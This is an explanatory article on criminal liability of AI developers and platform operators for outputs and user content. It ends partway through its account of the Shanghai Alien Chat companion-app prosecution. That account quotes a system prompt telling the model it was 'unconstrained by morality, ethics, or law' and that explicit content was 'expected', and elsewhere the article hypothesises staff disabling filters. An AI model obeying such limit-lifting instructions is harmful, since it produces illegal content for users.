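# Criminal investigations of AI developers over what their models produce

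## What a criminal investigation is, and how an AI company can be liable for an output

A criminal investigation is an inquiry by police, prosecutors or judges into whether someone committed a crime. Since 2024, prosecutors in several countries have opened such inquiries into companies that develop generative AI and the people who run them. The suspected crime concerns a model output, meaning text, an image, audio or video that an AI model generates, usually in answer to a user's request. The company under investigation is often the developer, meaning the company that trained the model. The developer may also run the service through which people use the model.

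Opening a criminal investigation does not establish guilt, and the investigation may end without charges. A regulator, which is a public body that supervises a sector or enforces a statute, can also respond to a harmful output by ordering changes and imposing fines without accusing anyone of a crime. People who suffer harm can sue.

| | Regulator | Civil suit | Criminal investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
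| Who starts it | The agency, on its own initiative or after a complaint | An injured person or company; in the United States also a state attorney general | Police or a prosecutor; in France a victim's complaint can also bring in an investigating judge |
| Powers to obtain evidence | Requests for information and inspections, with fines for refusal | Disclosure under a court's supervision, broad in the United States and narrow in most of Europe | Binding demands for documents, searches, seizure of devices, questioning of suspects, sometimes in custody |
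| Standard of proof | Depends on the statute; usually below the criminal one | In the United States, usually "more likely than not" | Suspicion is enough to begin; an American conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a French one the court's firm inner conviction |
| Possible targets | Mostly companies that the statute covers | Anyone who owed the claimant a legal duty | Individuals, and companies where the law allows it |
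| Possible results | Orders to change or withdraw a service, administrative fines | Damages, an injunction, a settlement | No charge, a settlement with prosecutors, or a trial; fines, and prison for individuals |

Criminal investigators can use their strongest powers early, when they have little more than a suspicion. The highest standard of proof applies only if the case reaches trial. Police can therefore search a company's offices and question its executives even if no court ever rules on whether the output was a crime.

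A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and, depending on the state, can sue a company, prosecute it, or do both. Both civil and criminal inquiries use subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents or testimony, so a subpoena alone does not show which kind of inquiry it is. In June 2026 several states subpoenaed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over the safety of its users. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) mentioned no suspected offence, and the attorneys general whom the Associated Press asked for details had not replied. Florida's inquiry into OpenAI is plainly criminal, because the Florida Attorney General's Office assigned it to the Office of Statewide Prosecution and cited the state's rule on aiding and abetting in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). The same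 attorney general is also suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a separate action that Rinkerman (2026) describes as the first of its kind by a state. To tell whether an inquiry is criminal, it helps to check which office sent the demand and whether a crime is named.

### From an illegal image to a company

A prosecutor generally has to prove an act and a mens rea, the state of mind that the crime requires. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, sets out the usual American levels of mens rea. People act knowingly when they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal, and wilfully when they also know that the conduct is unlawful. Deliberately avoiding the facts, or "willful blindness", can substitute for knowledge. If the crime requires a result, such as a death, the prosecutor must also prove causation, meaning that the conduct led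 to the result and the link between them is not too remote.

This scheme is hard to apply to generative models. Developers cannot foresee each output, and the same request can produce different answers, so a model can produce a harmful output that no one at the company chose. To get around this difficulty, prosecutors can treat the company as the author of the output, as an accomplice of the user, or as the careless maker of a dangerous product.

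Suppose a user asks an online image generator for a realistic sexual image of a child, and the model produces one. The image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in any country whose law covers generated images, as German law does for realistic ones. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) worked through many versions of this case, changing features of the system such as its filters or terms of use. Two Bavarian cybercrime prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed the case separately under German law, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. Their conclusions are expert opinion and do not bind any court, but they are unusually close to how a prosecutor would think.

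A prosecutor could treat the company as the author of the image, on the theory that the company built and runs the model that made it. The prosecutor would have to show that making the image was the company's own act and that someone there knew what the model was making. Knowledge is the obstacle, since ordinarily nobody at the company sees the image before the user does. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues treat the user as the main offender because the user sets the generation in motion. In their analysis, someone at the company could become a main offender through a further act, such as selling users' stored images while aware that some are CSAM.

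Civil courts have been more willing to treat a company as the author of its AI's output. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court barred Google from repeating false claims about two German publishing companies. The claims had appeared in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany Google's search results. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the court reasoned that the feature produces a new narrative, with assertions found in none of the cited pages, and that Google is responsible for them as its own statements. But the ruling was a preliminary injunction, which under German law does not require a guilty mind (mens rea). A criminal court that took the same view of authorship could attribute the act to the company, but it would still need to find mens rea.

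**The company as accomplice.** Accomplice liability is criminal responsibility for helping or encouraging another person's crime. The prosecutor must prove that the user committed the offence, that someone at the company assisted it, and that this person had the required intent. The intent requirement varies more between countries than the other two elements.

In Germany, someone who helps with a crime can be liable if they foresaw it as a real possibility and accepted it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore focus on safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, against harmful outputs. They think a charge of aiding is unlikely if the company used state-of-the-art moderation that cut the risk to a tolerable level. If it had weak filters or none, a court may infer that the people responsible knew the risk and took it. A clause in the terms of use that forbids such images does not help, and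 may even hurt, because it is evidence that the company saw the danger. The risk assessments that the EU's AI Act requires from providers of the largest models are arguably evidence of this too. As far as proof goes, a company is therefore worse off if it records a risk and does nothing than if it never records it, but it is best off if it records the risk and acts on it.

Their analysis also depends on how the company releases the model. If users download the model, its safeguards must be up to date at the time of download. If the company hosts it, the safeguards must be up to date at every request, because the company can still change the system. If a third party has modified the model, responsibility shifts mainly to whoever changed it last. German prosecutors might be able to bring the case even if the company, server and user were all abroad, because German law allows prosecution of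 CSAM offences wherever they occur.

American law requires more for aiding and abetting, generally an affirmative act done with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed. Just Security illustrates this with FedEx, which the Justice Department indicted in 2014 for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. The indictment alleged that federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned the company, but prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge had voiced doubts that they could prove intent. FedEx had served the pharmacies as it served its other customers. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), holding that a platform does not aid terrorism merely by offering a general service that terrorists also use. Daily Journal's *Who's guilty when AI helps kill* expects developers to rely on an older California case, *People v. Lauria*,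 in which the owner of a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes but had no stake in their trade. The court found that his knowledge alone did not prove he intended to further it.

In the case of the image, an American prosecutor would want evidence of something done for the benefit of offenders, such as an employee configuring the model to let such requests through or coaching users on how to word them. Poor filters and a general awareness of misuse might satisfy a German court but would probably fall short in an American one. The Justice Department has taken a similar position. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", in a speech about digital assets that he described as technology-neutral.

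**The company as negligent or reckless maker.** Negligence is failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, and recklessness is consciously disregarding a known risk. Neither is enough to convict over the image in Germany, where the CSAM offence requires intent. They matter when a chatbot's answer precedes a death or an injury, since many countries punish careless killing.

Precedents from other products are discouraging for prosecutors. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and preferred to save money, but a jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the distracted backup driver instead. Just Security infers that a developer would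 be at risk mainly if it chose to leave out feasible and widely recognised safeguards after repeated, credible warnings about a specific and serious harm. Causation is also a problem, because the victim is harmed only after a person decides to act on the chatbot's answer.

French law makes it easier to convict a company of carelessness than to convict a director. Under *Code pénal, article 121-3* (2017), an individual who only indirectly caused the harm is guilty only if they committed a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific legal duty of care, or a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of. A company can be guilty of involuntary homicide or injury because of a director's ordinary carelessness, even if the director is not guilty. French legislators created this difference deliberately in 2000.

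### Whose guilty mind

Corporate criminal liability is the set of rules under which a company can itself be guilty of a crime. A company can know or intend something only through people, and the rules differ on whose knowledge and intent count as the company's.

Under the US federal doctrine of *respondeat superior*, a company can be guilty of a crime committed by almost any employee. The Supreme Court held in *New York Central* (1909), a case about illegal rebates to favoured railway customers, that the employee must have acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The developer in the example could therefore be convicted if a single engineer knowingly disabled the filter to retain paying users. *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) dismisses the doctrine as an "antiquated gimmick" that sometimes lets plainly criminal companies go free. AI development is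 a likely place for that to happen, because a model has so many contributors that perhaps none of them individually knows enough to be guilty.

The French rule is narrower. Under article 121-2 of the penal code, companies answer for offences that their "organs or representatives" commit on their behalf. The Conseil constitutionnel, in its *Commentaire, Décision n° 2020-865 QPC du 19 novembre 2020* (2020), describes this as liability by reflection, meaning that the company's guilt follows from an offence committed by a human being, and the prosecutor need not prove a separate fault by the company. A managing director or the chair of the board is an organ, for example. An employee can be a representative, but only if the company has delegated power to them, along with the authority and means to use it. A ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale confirms that a company is not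 liable for offences by an ordinary employee with no power to represent it, even when the company profits from them. The engineer who disabled the filter would therefore not make a French company guilty, unless a director had ordered or knowingly allowed it. The prosecutor must also identify the organ or representative who committed the offence. For a time the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, was willing to presume that one had been at fault, but it has gone back to requiring identification.

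In France, however, companies cannot be held criminally liable for offences under the press law of 1881, or for certain others that follow its rules on who is responsible, such as glorifying terrorism. When a chatbot's words fall under those provisions, investigators such as those examining X and xAI in Paris can pursue only individuals. Germany has no corporate criminal liability at all, so Mojica-Hanke and colleagues look for a guilty individual, usually the company's legal representative.

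A model's own "intent" does not count under either the American or the French rule. Both require a person who has committed a crime, and a model is not a legal person, an employee or a corporate organ. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the criminal-law scholar Thomas Weigend argues that stretching the rules to cover AI systems would not work, because corporate liability that transfers an agent's guilt to the company presupposes a blameworthy human decision, and an AI system makes none. He would accept a new statute that punishes companies for harm by AI systems they control and benefit from, provided that the company was at least negligent in programming, testing or supervising them.

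Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should presume that programs intend the foreseeable results of what they do, and should hold the people behind them to a standard of reasonable care. They point out that requiring actual intent usually serves to protect human liberty and to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech, and that a program has no liberty and feels no fear. Their argument is persuasive for damages but much less so for punishment, because the defendant who might go to prison is a human being, to whom both reasons still apply. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*,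 explore convicting the AI itself where no guilty human can be found.

These are proposals, and courts have so far kept looking for a person who acted. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that when an AI agent enters a computer system, a human does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Masnick (2026) remarks in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law* that the hard part is working out which human. Automation also does not necessarily protect a company from an accusation that it knew. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a civil suit over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook, Meta answered that software, not staff, had reviewed the ads. The judge called this "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, objects with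 some justification that the judge skipped the real question of when a machine's processing amounts to knowledge.

### Intermediary protection

A company may also have a defence in intermediary protection, which shields an online service from liability for content that its users supply. In the United States, this protection rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by "another information content provider".

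Section 230 is no defence to federal criminal charges, including those over CSAM, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Section 230* (2021). States may enforce laws that are consistent with Section 230, but it bars liability under inconsistent ones, and that bar covers most state prosecutions as well as civil suits. A state prosecutor who charges a developer over an output, as Florida's might, has to be ready to show that the output was not somebody else's content. Section 230 has also become less convenient for companies since 10 August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit held, in litigation against social media companies, that it is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, complains that the law's main point had been to let defendants get out of bad cases quickly.

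Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a service that stores content at a user's request is not liable for it if the service has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal or, once it does, promptly removes or blocks it. Unlike Section 230, the rule makes no exception for serious crime, and it depends in every case on what the company knew. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues apply the rule to images that a generator keeps on its servers. On their reading, the provider commits no crime by storing an illegal image unless someone there learns of it and leaves it in place. The rule concerns storage, and it is much more doubtful that it can also cover generating the image.

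Both protections therefore depend on whether generated content comes from the user. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* traces an output to the user's prompt, the training data and the algorithm that interprets the prompt. Only the prompt comes from the user. In the example, the model generated the whole image from the user's idea. Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) supports the companies' position and warns that leaving generative AI outside Section 230 could stifle innovation and deprive consumers of useful tools.

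American trial courts have ruled differently depending largely on what the AI did. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts a 2024 ruling that X kept its legal protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts with rulings against Meta where AI had helped to write advertisements. In March 2026 the judge in *Bouck* refused Meta the protection because its tools had allegedly generated some of the false text. Scammers had prompted the tools, but the judge found that the language was "still the creation of Meta". The same day, the judge dismissed a companion suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that algorithms had spread the scammers' own ads. A Munich court rejected Google's argument that it was a mere host under the Digital Services Act. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that one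 of the court's grounds was that victims of machine-made falsehoods would otherwise have no remedy. These are all first-instance decisions in civil cases, and the law firm SKW Schwarz points to another 2026 German ruling that took a different approach.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped create the ads, but the same argument led the judge to dismiss their case in June 2026. The judge reasoned that if the false statements were Meta's, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred it from proceeding under state law. A state prosecutor could face a similar difficulty, because the state must call the output the company's own work to overcome Section 230 and call the crime the user's to prove complicity. The two claims are compatible, since Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a content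 provider. But a prosecutor who makes both still has to find a person at the company who meant to help the user commit the crime.

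## Prosecutions of platforms for what users did, 1998 to 2024

Prosecutors tried to hold people at internet companies criminally responsible long before generative AI. In the older cases, a user had committed the main offence, and the dispute was over what the people running the service knew and could have done about it.

### CompuServe and Google

Felix Somm ran the German subsidiary of CompuServe, an American online service. The subsidiary maintained the dial-in points that connected German customers to the parent company's computers in the United States. Those computers stored newsgroups, public message boards where people could post files. On 22 November 1995 police searched the subsidiary's offices near Munich, on suspicion that CompuServe was spreading CSAM with the approval of the people in charge. They named five newsgroups to Somm, who immediately asked the parent company to block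 them. In December they gave him a list of 282, which he forwarded the same day, and the American company blocked most of them. It reopened most of those in February 1996, after introducing software that let parents restrict what their children could see. Prosecutors wrote to Somm that this was not enough, and police continued to find illegal images.

In 1998 a Munich local court convicted Somm of helping to disseminate illegal pornography in 13 cases, acting jointly with the parent company. It gave him a suspended two-year sentence and ordered him to pay 100,000 marks. The court accepted that the subsidiary had no technical way to block a newsgroup, but found that the parent could easily have done so and that Somm had deliberately cooperated with it. It also found him negligent for overlooking three video games on the parent's service, including *Doom*, that a federal board had listed as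 harmful to young people. The Herald reported that the judge accused CompuServe of putting profit before protecting young people and wanted the verdict to deter other providers.

Kuner, who translated the judgment into English, objects that the court interpreted knowledge too broadly. The court found that Somm knew of the content because almost anyone could have reached it through CompuServe, whereas most German commentators had thought the law required positive knowledge of the illegal material. Kuner also criticises the court for attributing the parent company's decisions to Somm, since German criminal law rests on personal responsibility.

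After the verdict, Tech Monitor expected the prosecutors to join the defence in appealing on Somm's behalf, and it later reported that they agreed the technology to block the material had not been available to him. The Munich Regional Court acquitted Somm in November 1999. According to Schnur (2000), in *Ruling against Compuserve Managing Director Quashed*, the court ruled out joint guilt because CompuServe Germany was a genuine subsidiary, and it ruled out aiding because nothing Somm did had caused the offence. It also applied a statutory protection for companies that only provide access to other people's content. The local court had refused him that protection because the subsidiary had no customers of its own.

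Although the police had given Somm detailed notice, he was not guilty because he could only pass it on. The people who could have blocked the newsgroups worked in the United States and were not put on trial.

The Google case in Milan began with a 2006 video of pupils at a Turin school bullying a disabled classmate. One of them uploaded it to Google Video, a predecessor of YouTube. Milan prosecutors charged four Google executives with defamation and unlawful handling of personal data, although none of them had anything to do with the video. The prosecutors argued that the video had topped a most-viewed list and that Google should have noticed it. Google replied that it could not preview everything its users posted and had not known of the video. Google took the video down two hours after the authorities notified it, according to JURIST's *Italy court overturns conviction of Google executives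 for privacy violation* (2012), though the two sides disputed how quickly it had reacted to earlier complaints.

In 2010 the trial court acquitted all four defendants of defamation but convicted three of the data offence (Moscon, *The Italian Google Verdict*, 2010). The three received suspended sentences of six months. The Milan Court of Appeals reversed the convictions on 21 December 2012, holding that "no crime has been committed" (quoted in Berliri and Colonna, *Italy*, 2013). The appeal judges also rejected any duty to screen videos before users post them (Orrick, *Italy's High Court Upholds Acquittal of Google Executives In Video Privacy Case*, 2013).

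Italy's Court of Cassation confirmed the acquittals a year later. It reasoned that the executives were not "data controllers", the people legally answerable for the personal data in the video (The Register, *Google closes briefcase on Italian job*, 2014). But the court held that a host becomes answerable, and can commit the offence, if it learns of illegal data and fails to remove it promptly.

### Backpage

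Backpage.com was an American classified ads site that earned most of its money from adult ads, many of them for prostitution. In 2016, California charged its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and its founders, Michael Lacey and James Larkin, with pimping. State judges twice dismissed the pimping charges under Section 230 because users had supplied the ads.

Section 230 does not bar federal criminal prosecutions. In 2018 federal prosecutors indicted Backpage founders Michael Lacey and James Larkin and five others under the Travel Act, which makes it a crime to use the internet or other interstate facilities with the intent to promote certain illegal businesses, including prostitution. The same year Congress amended Section 230 to let states prosecute some prostitution and sex-trafficking offences.

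The federal case was stronger than the ones against Somm and Google because Backpage's staff had worked on the ads. A Senate subcommittee reported in January 2017 that Backpage's filters deleted words suggesting illegal services, including some that suggested the person advertised was a child, and that the company then published the rest of the ad. These deletions made it hard to claim that the company had not understood the ads. Ferrer pleaded guilty and testified against his former colleagues.

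Even so, the results were mixed. The first trial ended in a mistrial in 2021, after prosecutors and their witnesses dwelt on child trafficking, which was not among the charges. Larkin died shortly before the second began. In November 2023 the jury convicted two executives, Scott Spear and John Brunst, of conspiring to facilitate prostitution and of money laundering. It acquitted two managers who had supervised ad moderation. It convicted Lacey of one count of money laundering but could not agree on 84 others. The judge later acquitted him of dozens of those for lack of evidence. In August 2024 she sentenced Lacey to five years in prison, and Spear and Brunst to ten years each. All three appealed.

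The nearest equivalent to Backpage's conduct at an AI company would be an employee rewriting a filter so that forbidden requests get through in a less obvious form. But the Backpage verdicts illustrate that proving a company worked this way does not prove which of its people intended the crime.

### The French platform offence

French prosecutors could already charge the operator of an illegal marketplace as an accomplice of its sellers. In November 2022 deputies from President Macron's party proposed a separate offence in *Amendement n° 771* (Belhamiti, Lebec and colleagues, 2022). They cited a complaint from JUNALCO, the national authority for prosecuting organised crime, that a complicity charge required an investigating judge to take on all the transactions on the site, which swamped investigators without stopping the platform. A separate offence would let investigators begin with the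 platform and hand individual deals in drugs, weapons or stolen data to other teams. It would also let them open a case in France when the sellers were abroad, infiltrate the site and capture data remotely. Germany had created a similar offence in 2021 for the same reason.

The offence became article 323-3-2 of the penal code in January 2023. A prosecutor has to prove two things about the operator:

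- The operator either reserved the platform for people who hide their connections, as markets on the dark web do, or neglected certain legal duties. The duties now include keeping some connection data, publishing reports on moderation, giving users a way to report illegal content, and telling the authorities about suspected crimes.
- The operator knowingly let users trade in products, content or services that are manifestly illegal.

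The deputies said this wording would protect platforms acting in good faith, since it would not cover a site merely because some users posted illegal offers there. Parliament has since extended the offence. A 2024 law applied it to online platforms more broadly, and a June 2025 law tied it to the EU's Digital Services Act (Mullenex, 2026, *Article 323-3-2 of the French Criminal Code*). The 2025 law also raised the maximum sentence from five years to seven, and an organised group can now face ten years and a fine of one million euros. Mullenex, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, notes that the offence drew little debate at first because people understood it to concern weapons and drugs on the dark web. Paris prosecutors now use it against mainstream services, including X.

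Electron Libre argues that the offence conflicts with the European limits on platforms' liability, which take precedence over national law. But those limits do not protect a host that knowingly leaves illegal content up, so much depends on what French judges accept as knowledge. Mullenex asks whether repeated takedown notices would be enough, and how a failure to publish an annual moderation report could be directly connected to an illegal sale. Defendants can also argue that France never notified the European Commission of the 2023 law, as EU rules may have required. An investigating judge has rejected that argument, but Mullenex thinks it has a real chance of succeeding. As of March 2026, no prosecution under the article had succeeded.

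### The arrest of Pavel Durov

The article's best-known target is Pavel Durov, who founded and runs Telegram, a messaging app with more than a billion users. French police arrested him at Le Bourget airport, near Paris, on 24 August 2024. After a preliminary inquiry, the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office had opened a judicial investigation on 8 July, the stage at which independent investigating judges take over. Dufourq (2024) sets out the twelve offences under investigation, which show that prosecutors used the new platform offence alongside complicity. The platform offence, committed as part of an organised group, heads the list. Several others are for complicity in users' crimes, including the distribution of CSAM, drug dealing and fraud. Prosecutors also alleged money laundering, criminal conspiracy and the supply of encryption tools without the declarations that French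 law requires.

The remaining offence was refusing to hand over information that the authorities needed for lawful interceptions. Telegram's failure to respond to the police was central to the case. When the judges placed Durov under formal investigation on 28 August, the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, said that Telegram had answered almost no judicial requests. Noude (2026) also reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that the company ignored official requests while CSAM circulated on its channels.

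Prosecutors could use these refusals in two ways. A refusal can be an offence in itself, whatever Telegram's users did. It can also be evidence of knowledge, because the company can learn about an account and a suspected crime from a request that identifies them. A manager who receives many such requests, answers none and leaves the accounts open will find it hard to plead ignorance. But this inference holds only for requests that reached someone with authority and described the crime well enough to act on.

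Telegram first responded that it is absurd to hold a platform or its owner responsible for other people's abuse of it (Fortune, 2024). When French judges questioned Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, in December 2024, he said that he had "realised the seriousness of all the allegations", according to eNCA's *Telegram boss admits 'seriousness' of French allegations*. He had initially blamed the French authorities for not alerting Telegram, saying they knew where he was and had his personal Telegram account. He also acknowledged that criminals were increasingly using the service and promised to strengthen moderation. People working on organised-crime cases have since noticed better cooperation from the company, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025).

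The judges released Durov on bail of five million euros and at first barred him from leaving France. From July 2025 they let him travel to the United Arab Emirates for up to two weeks at a time, and that November they lifted the remaining restrictions. His lawyers have asked the Paris appeal court to throw out the charges and have challenged the case on constitutional grounds. Durov was questioned for a fourth time in July 2026, according to Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026), citing Le Figaro. Nearly two years after the arrest, the judges had not decided whether he should stand trial. He denies the allegations.

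People disagree about whether this case is about free speech. In a post quoted in *France summons Musk for questioning as X deepfake backlash grows* (2026), Durov accused France of persecuting every social network that gives people some freedom. In *Telegram : une arrestation justifiée ?* (2024), written for the French think tank Terra Nova, Padis sees the arrest as part of an emerging legal doctrine for regulating platforms. The charges mostly support Padis, since drug sales and CSAM are crimes in nearly every country and few people would defend them as speech.

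The underlying theory is more troubling because other governments can apply it to anything they call a crime. On 29 July 2026, Russia's Federal Security Service announced that it had charged Durov with aiding terrorism and issued an international warrant for his arrest. *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (Connor, 2026) reports that the agency accused Telegram's management of failing to remove channels, chats and bots that Ukrainian intelligence had allegedly used to organise attacks. Durov had left Russia in 2014 after resisting demands for user data.

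### Tornado Cash

Somm, the Google executives and Durov all ran services, or parts of them, that carried other people's content, whereas Roman Storm helped write a tool called Tornado Cash. It is a mixer, a program that pools cryptocurrency from many users so that outsiders cannot easily match a withdrawal with a deposit. Its users include people who want privacy and criminals hiding stolen money. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change the core program, which runs on a public blockchain. After that they could not stop a thief from using it, though they still worked on the website through which most people reached it.

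American prosecutors charged Storm in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions on North Korea and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They said he kept running and profiting from Tornado Cash even though he knew North Korean hackers were moving stolen funds through it. After a four-week trial in New York in the summer of 2025, the jury convicted him of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said the business had moved more than a billion dollars in criminal proceeds. To convict on the money-transmitting charge, jurors had to find that Storm knew the business was transmitting criminal money. The laundering and sanctions charges required them to find that he had joined an agreement to conceal the proceeds or to break the sanctions. The jurors gave no reasons,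 but some plausibly accepted that he knew about the criminal money while doubting that he intended to help conceal it or break the sanctions.

Meanwhile, in April 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told Justice Department prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users do or for unwitting breaches of regulations. The New York prosecutors then dropped the part of their case that rested on failure to register the business, but kept the part that rested on what Storm knew. Two weeks after the verdict, in his speech about writing code "without ill-intent", Matthew Galeotti also said that the department would not approve new charges of the kind on which the jury had convicted Storm if the software was truly decentralised, did no more than automate transactions between users and gave no third party control of their money.

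The policy has not ended Storm's case. Prosecutors want to retry him on the two undecided charges, and he has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction. DL News reported that the prosecutors' superiors at the Justice Department had been scrutinising the case. In August 2026, with his request for acquittal still pending, Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The policy guides prosecutors but does not change the law, and a later administration can withdraw it.

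The industry would prefer a statute, and Crypto Valley Journal reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution for their code. It also quotes a brief by the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group, warning that Storm's conviction would let the government prosecute "any software developer whose code is later misused by third parties". That warning is overstated, because the charge required knowledge and prosecutors relied on what Storm did after the code was public. But the case does put developers at risk if they learn of serious misuse and keep running the parts of the service they still control. There is less doubt about the liability of someone who runs a mixer directly. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Bitcoin Fog's operator in September 2026. The issues reported in Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto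 Mixer Conviction* were whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right place and whether the forensic evidence reliably linked him to the service.

### What carries over to generated content

The appeal rulings in Munich and Milan protect companies that carry or host content without knowing what it is. The courts would not convict a manager merely because illegal material was easy to find or because the company had not checked everything in advance. An AI developer can use only part of this defence. Google could argue that a stranger had made the video and that its first chance to act came after the upload. A company that hosts an image generator can filter the request before the image exists, and can block the image before the user sees it.

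Notice also works differently for hosts and AI developers. A host can delete a reported video, and prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing that it did not. A report about an image generator shows that the model can make a certain kind of image, but the next illegal image will be a new one. The closest comparison is Somm's case, because police had warned him about the newsgroups and the files on them kept changing. The local court thought the warning was enough to establish knowledge. The Regional Court acquitted him on other grounds, so the case does not settle whether a general warning is sufficient.

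Refusing to cooperate can be a crime in itself, but no court has yet decided whether Telegram's failure to respond to the authorities made Durov an accomplice to its users' crimes. It will be harder to argue complicity against a company that answers the police. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, points out that X enforces its rules, if imperfectly, whereas huge criminal markets grew on Telegram while it resisted the authorities.

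Storm's case is most relevant to AI models that people can download, because their developers, like Storm, cannot take the program back after releasing it.

None of these defendants had generated the illegal content. Backpage came closest, but its staff edited ads that users had written. In every case, prosecutors could point to someone outside the company who had committed the main crime. With a chatbot there may be no such person, because a user can ask an innocent question and get a defamatory or otherwise illegal answer. Prosecutors could not then treat the company as an accomplice, and would have to treat the answer as the company's own statement.

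## The first criminal cases over chatbot text: Shanghai and Ankara, 2024 to 2026

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted two people behind Alien Chat, a Chinese companion app, of producing obscene material for profit. The court held them responsible for text that the app's AI characters had written to users in private conversations. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. On 3 December 2026 the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjusted the offence but kept both sentences, and its ruling is final. Most Chinese newspapers give the defendants the pseudonyms Wang and Li.

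Wang and Li, whom Chinese reports call developers, connected their app to foreign large language models rather than training their own. They did so without the security assessment and registration that Chinese rules require.

### The evidence against Alien Chat

Wang and Li began work on the app in May 2023 and launched it the next month, offering young people intimate company and emotional support. In the first judgment, the court counted more than 116,000 registered users, of whom more than 24,000 paid, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). Their membership fees came to 3.63 million yuan, roughly $520,000. The app ranked its most popular characters and rewarded their creators, which the court saw as a way to draw in more users. Police arrested Wang and Li in April 2024 after a user reported the app, and the service stopped, according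 to Liu's *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026).

NetEase's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026) puts the total number of chats at more than four million. The authorities worked from a random sample of 150 paying users and 12,495 of their chats. The Xuhui police classed 3,618 of those chats (29 per cent) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one. Most of the sampled chats were not obscene, which is compatible with the defence's description of a companionship app on which sex was one use among several. The sample left out users who did not pay, about four fifths of those registered, so it does not give a figure for the app as a whole.

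The most damaging evidence was the system prompt, the standing instructions that an app sends to the model along with whatever the user types. The court found that the defendants' prompts allowed explicit sexual content and told the model that it could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law", according to *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026). In the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), Wang's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, acknowledged that another line told the model that explicit sexual content, among other things, was "expected". The court took the wording as proof of intent.

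The defendants reviewed the characters' background stories but made no real check of the conversations between users and characters. The court held that this violated the Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative AI Services, China's regulation on services such as chatbots, in force since August 2023.

In the older platform cases, prosecutors had to infer what a manager knew from police letters or a list of popular videos. Wang had put the expectation in writing, as an instruction to the model. Such a document would help even an American prosecutor, who must prove an affirmative act in aid of a crime. The line about explicit content makes it hard to believe that Wang did not know much of the conversation would be pornographic. Zhou says that Wang edited the prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. That may well have been the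 commercial aim, but Wang could have had that aim and still known what the model would produce.

### Who produced the text

The defence had a better argument about the word "produce". Liu recounts that the authorities themselves changed their minds about the offence at almost every stage of the case against Wang.

| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
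| Police detain Wang | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating obscene material for profit; illegal use of information networks |
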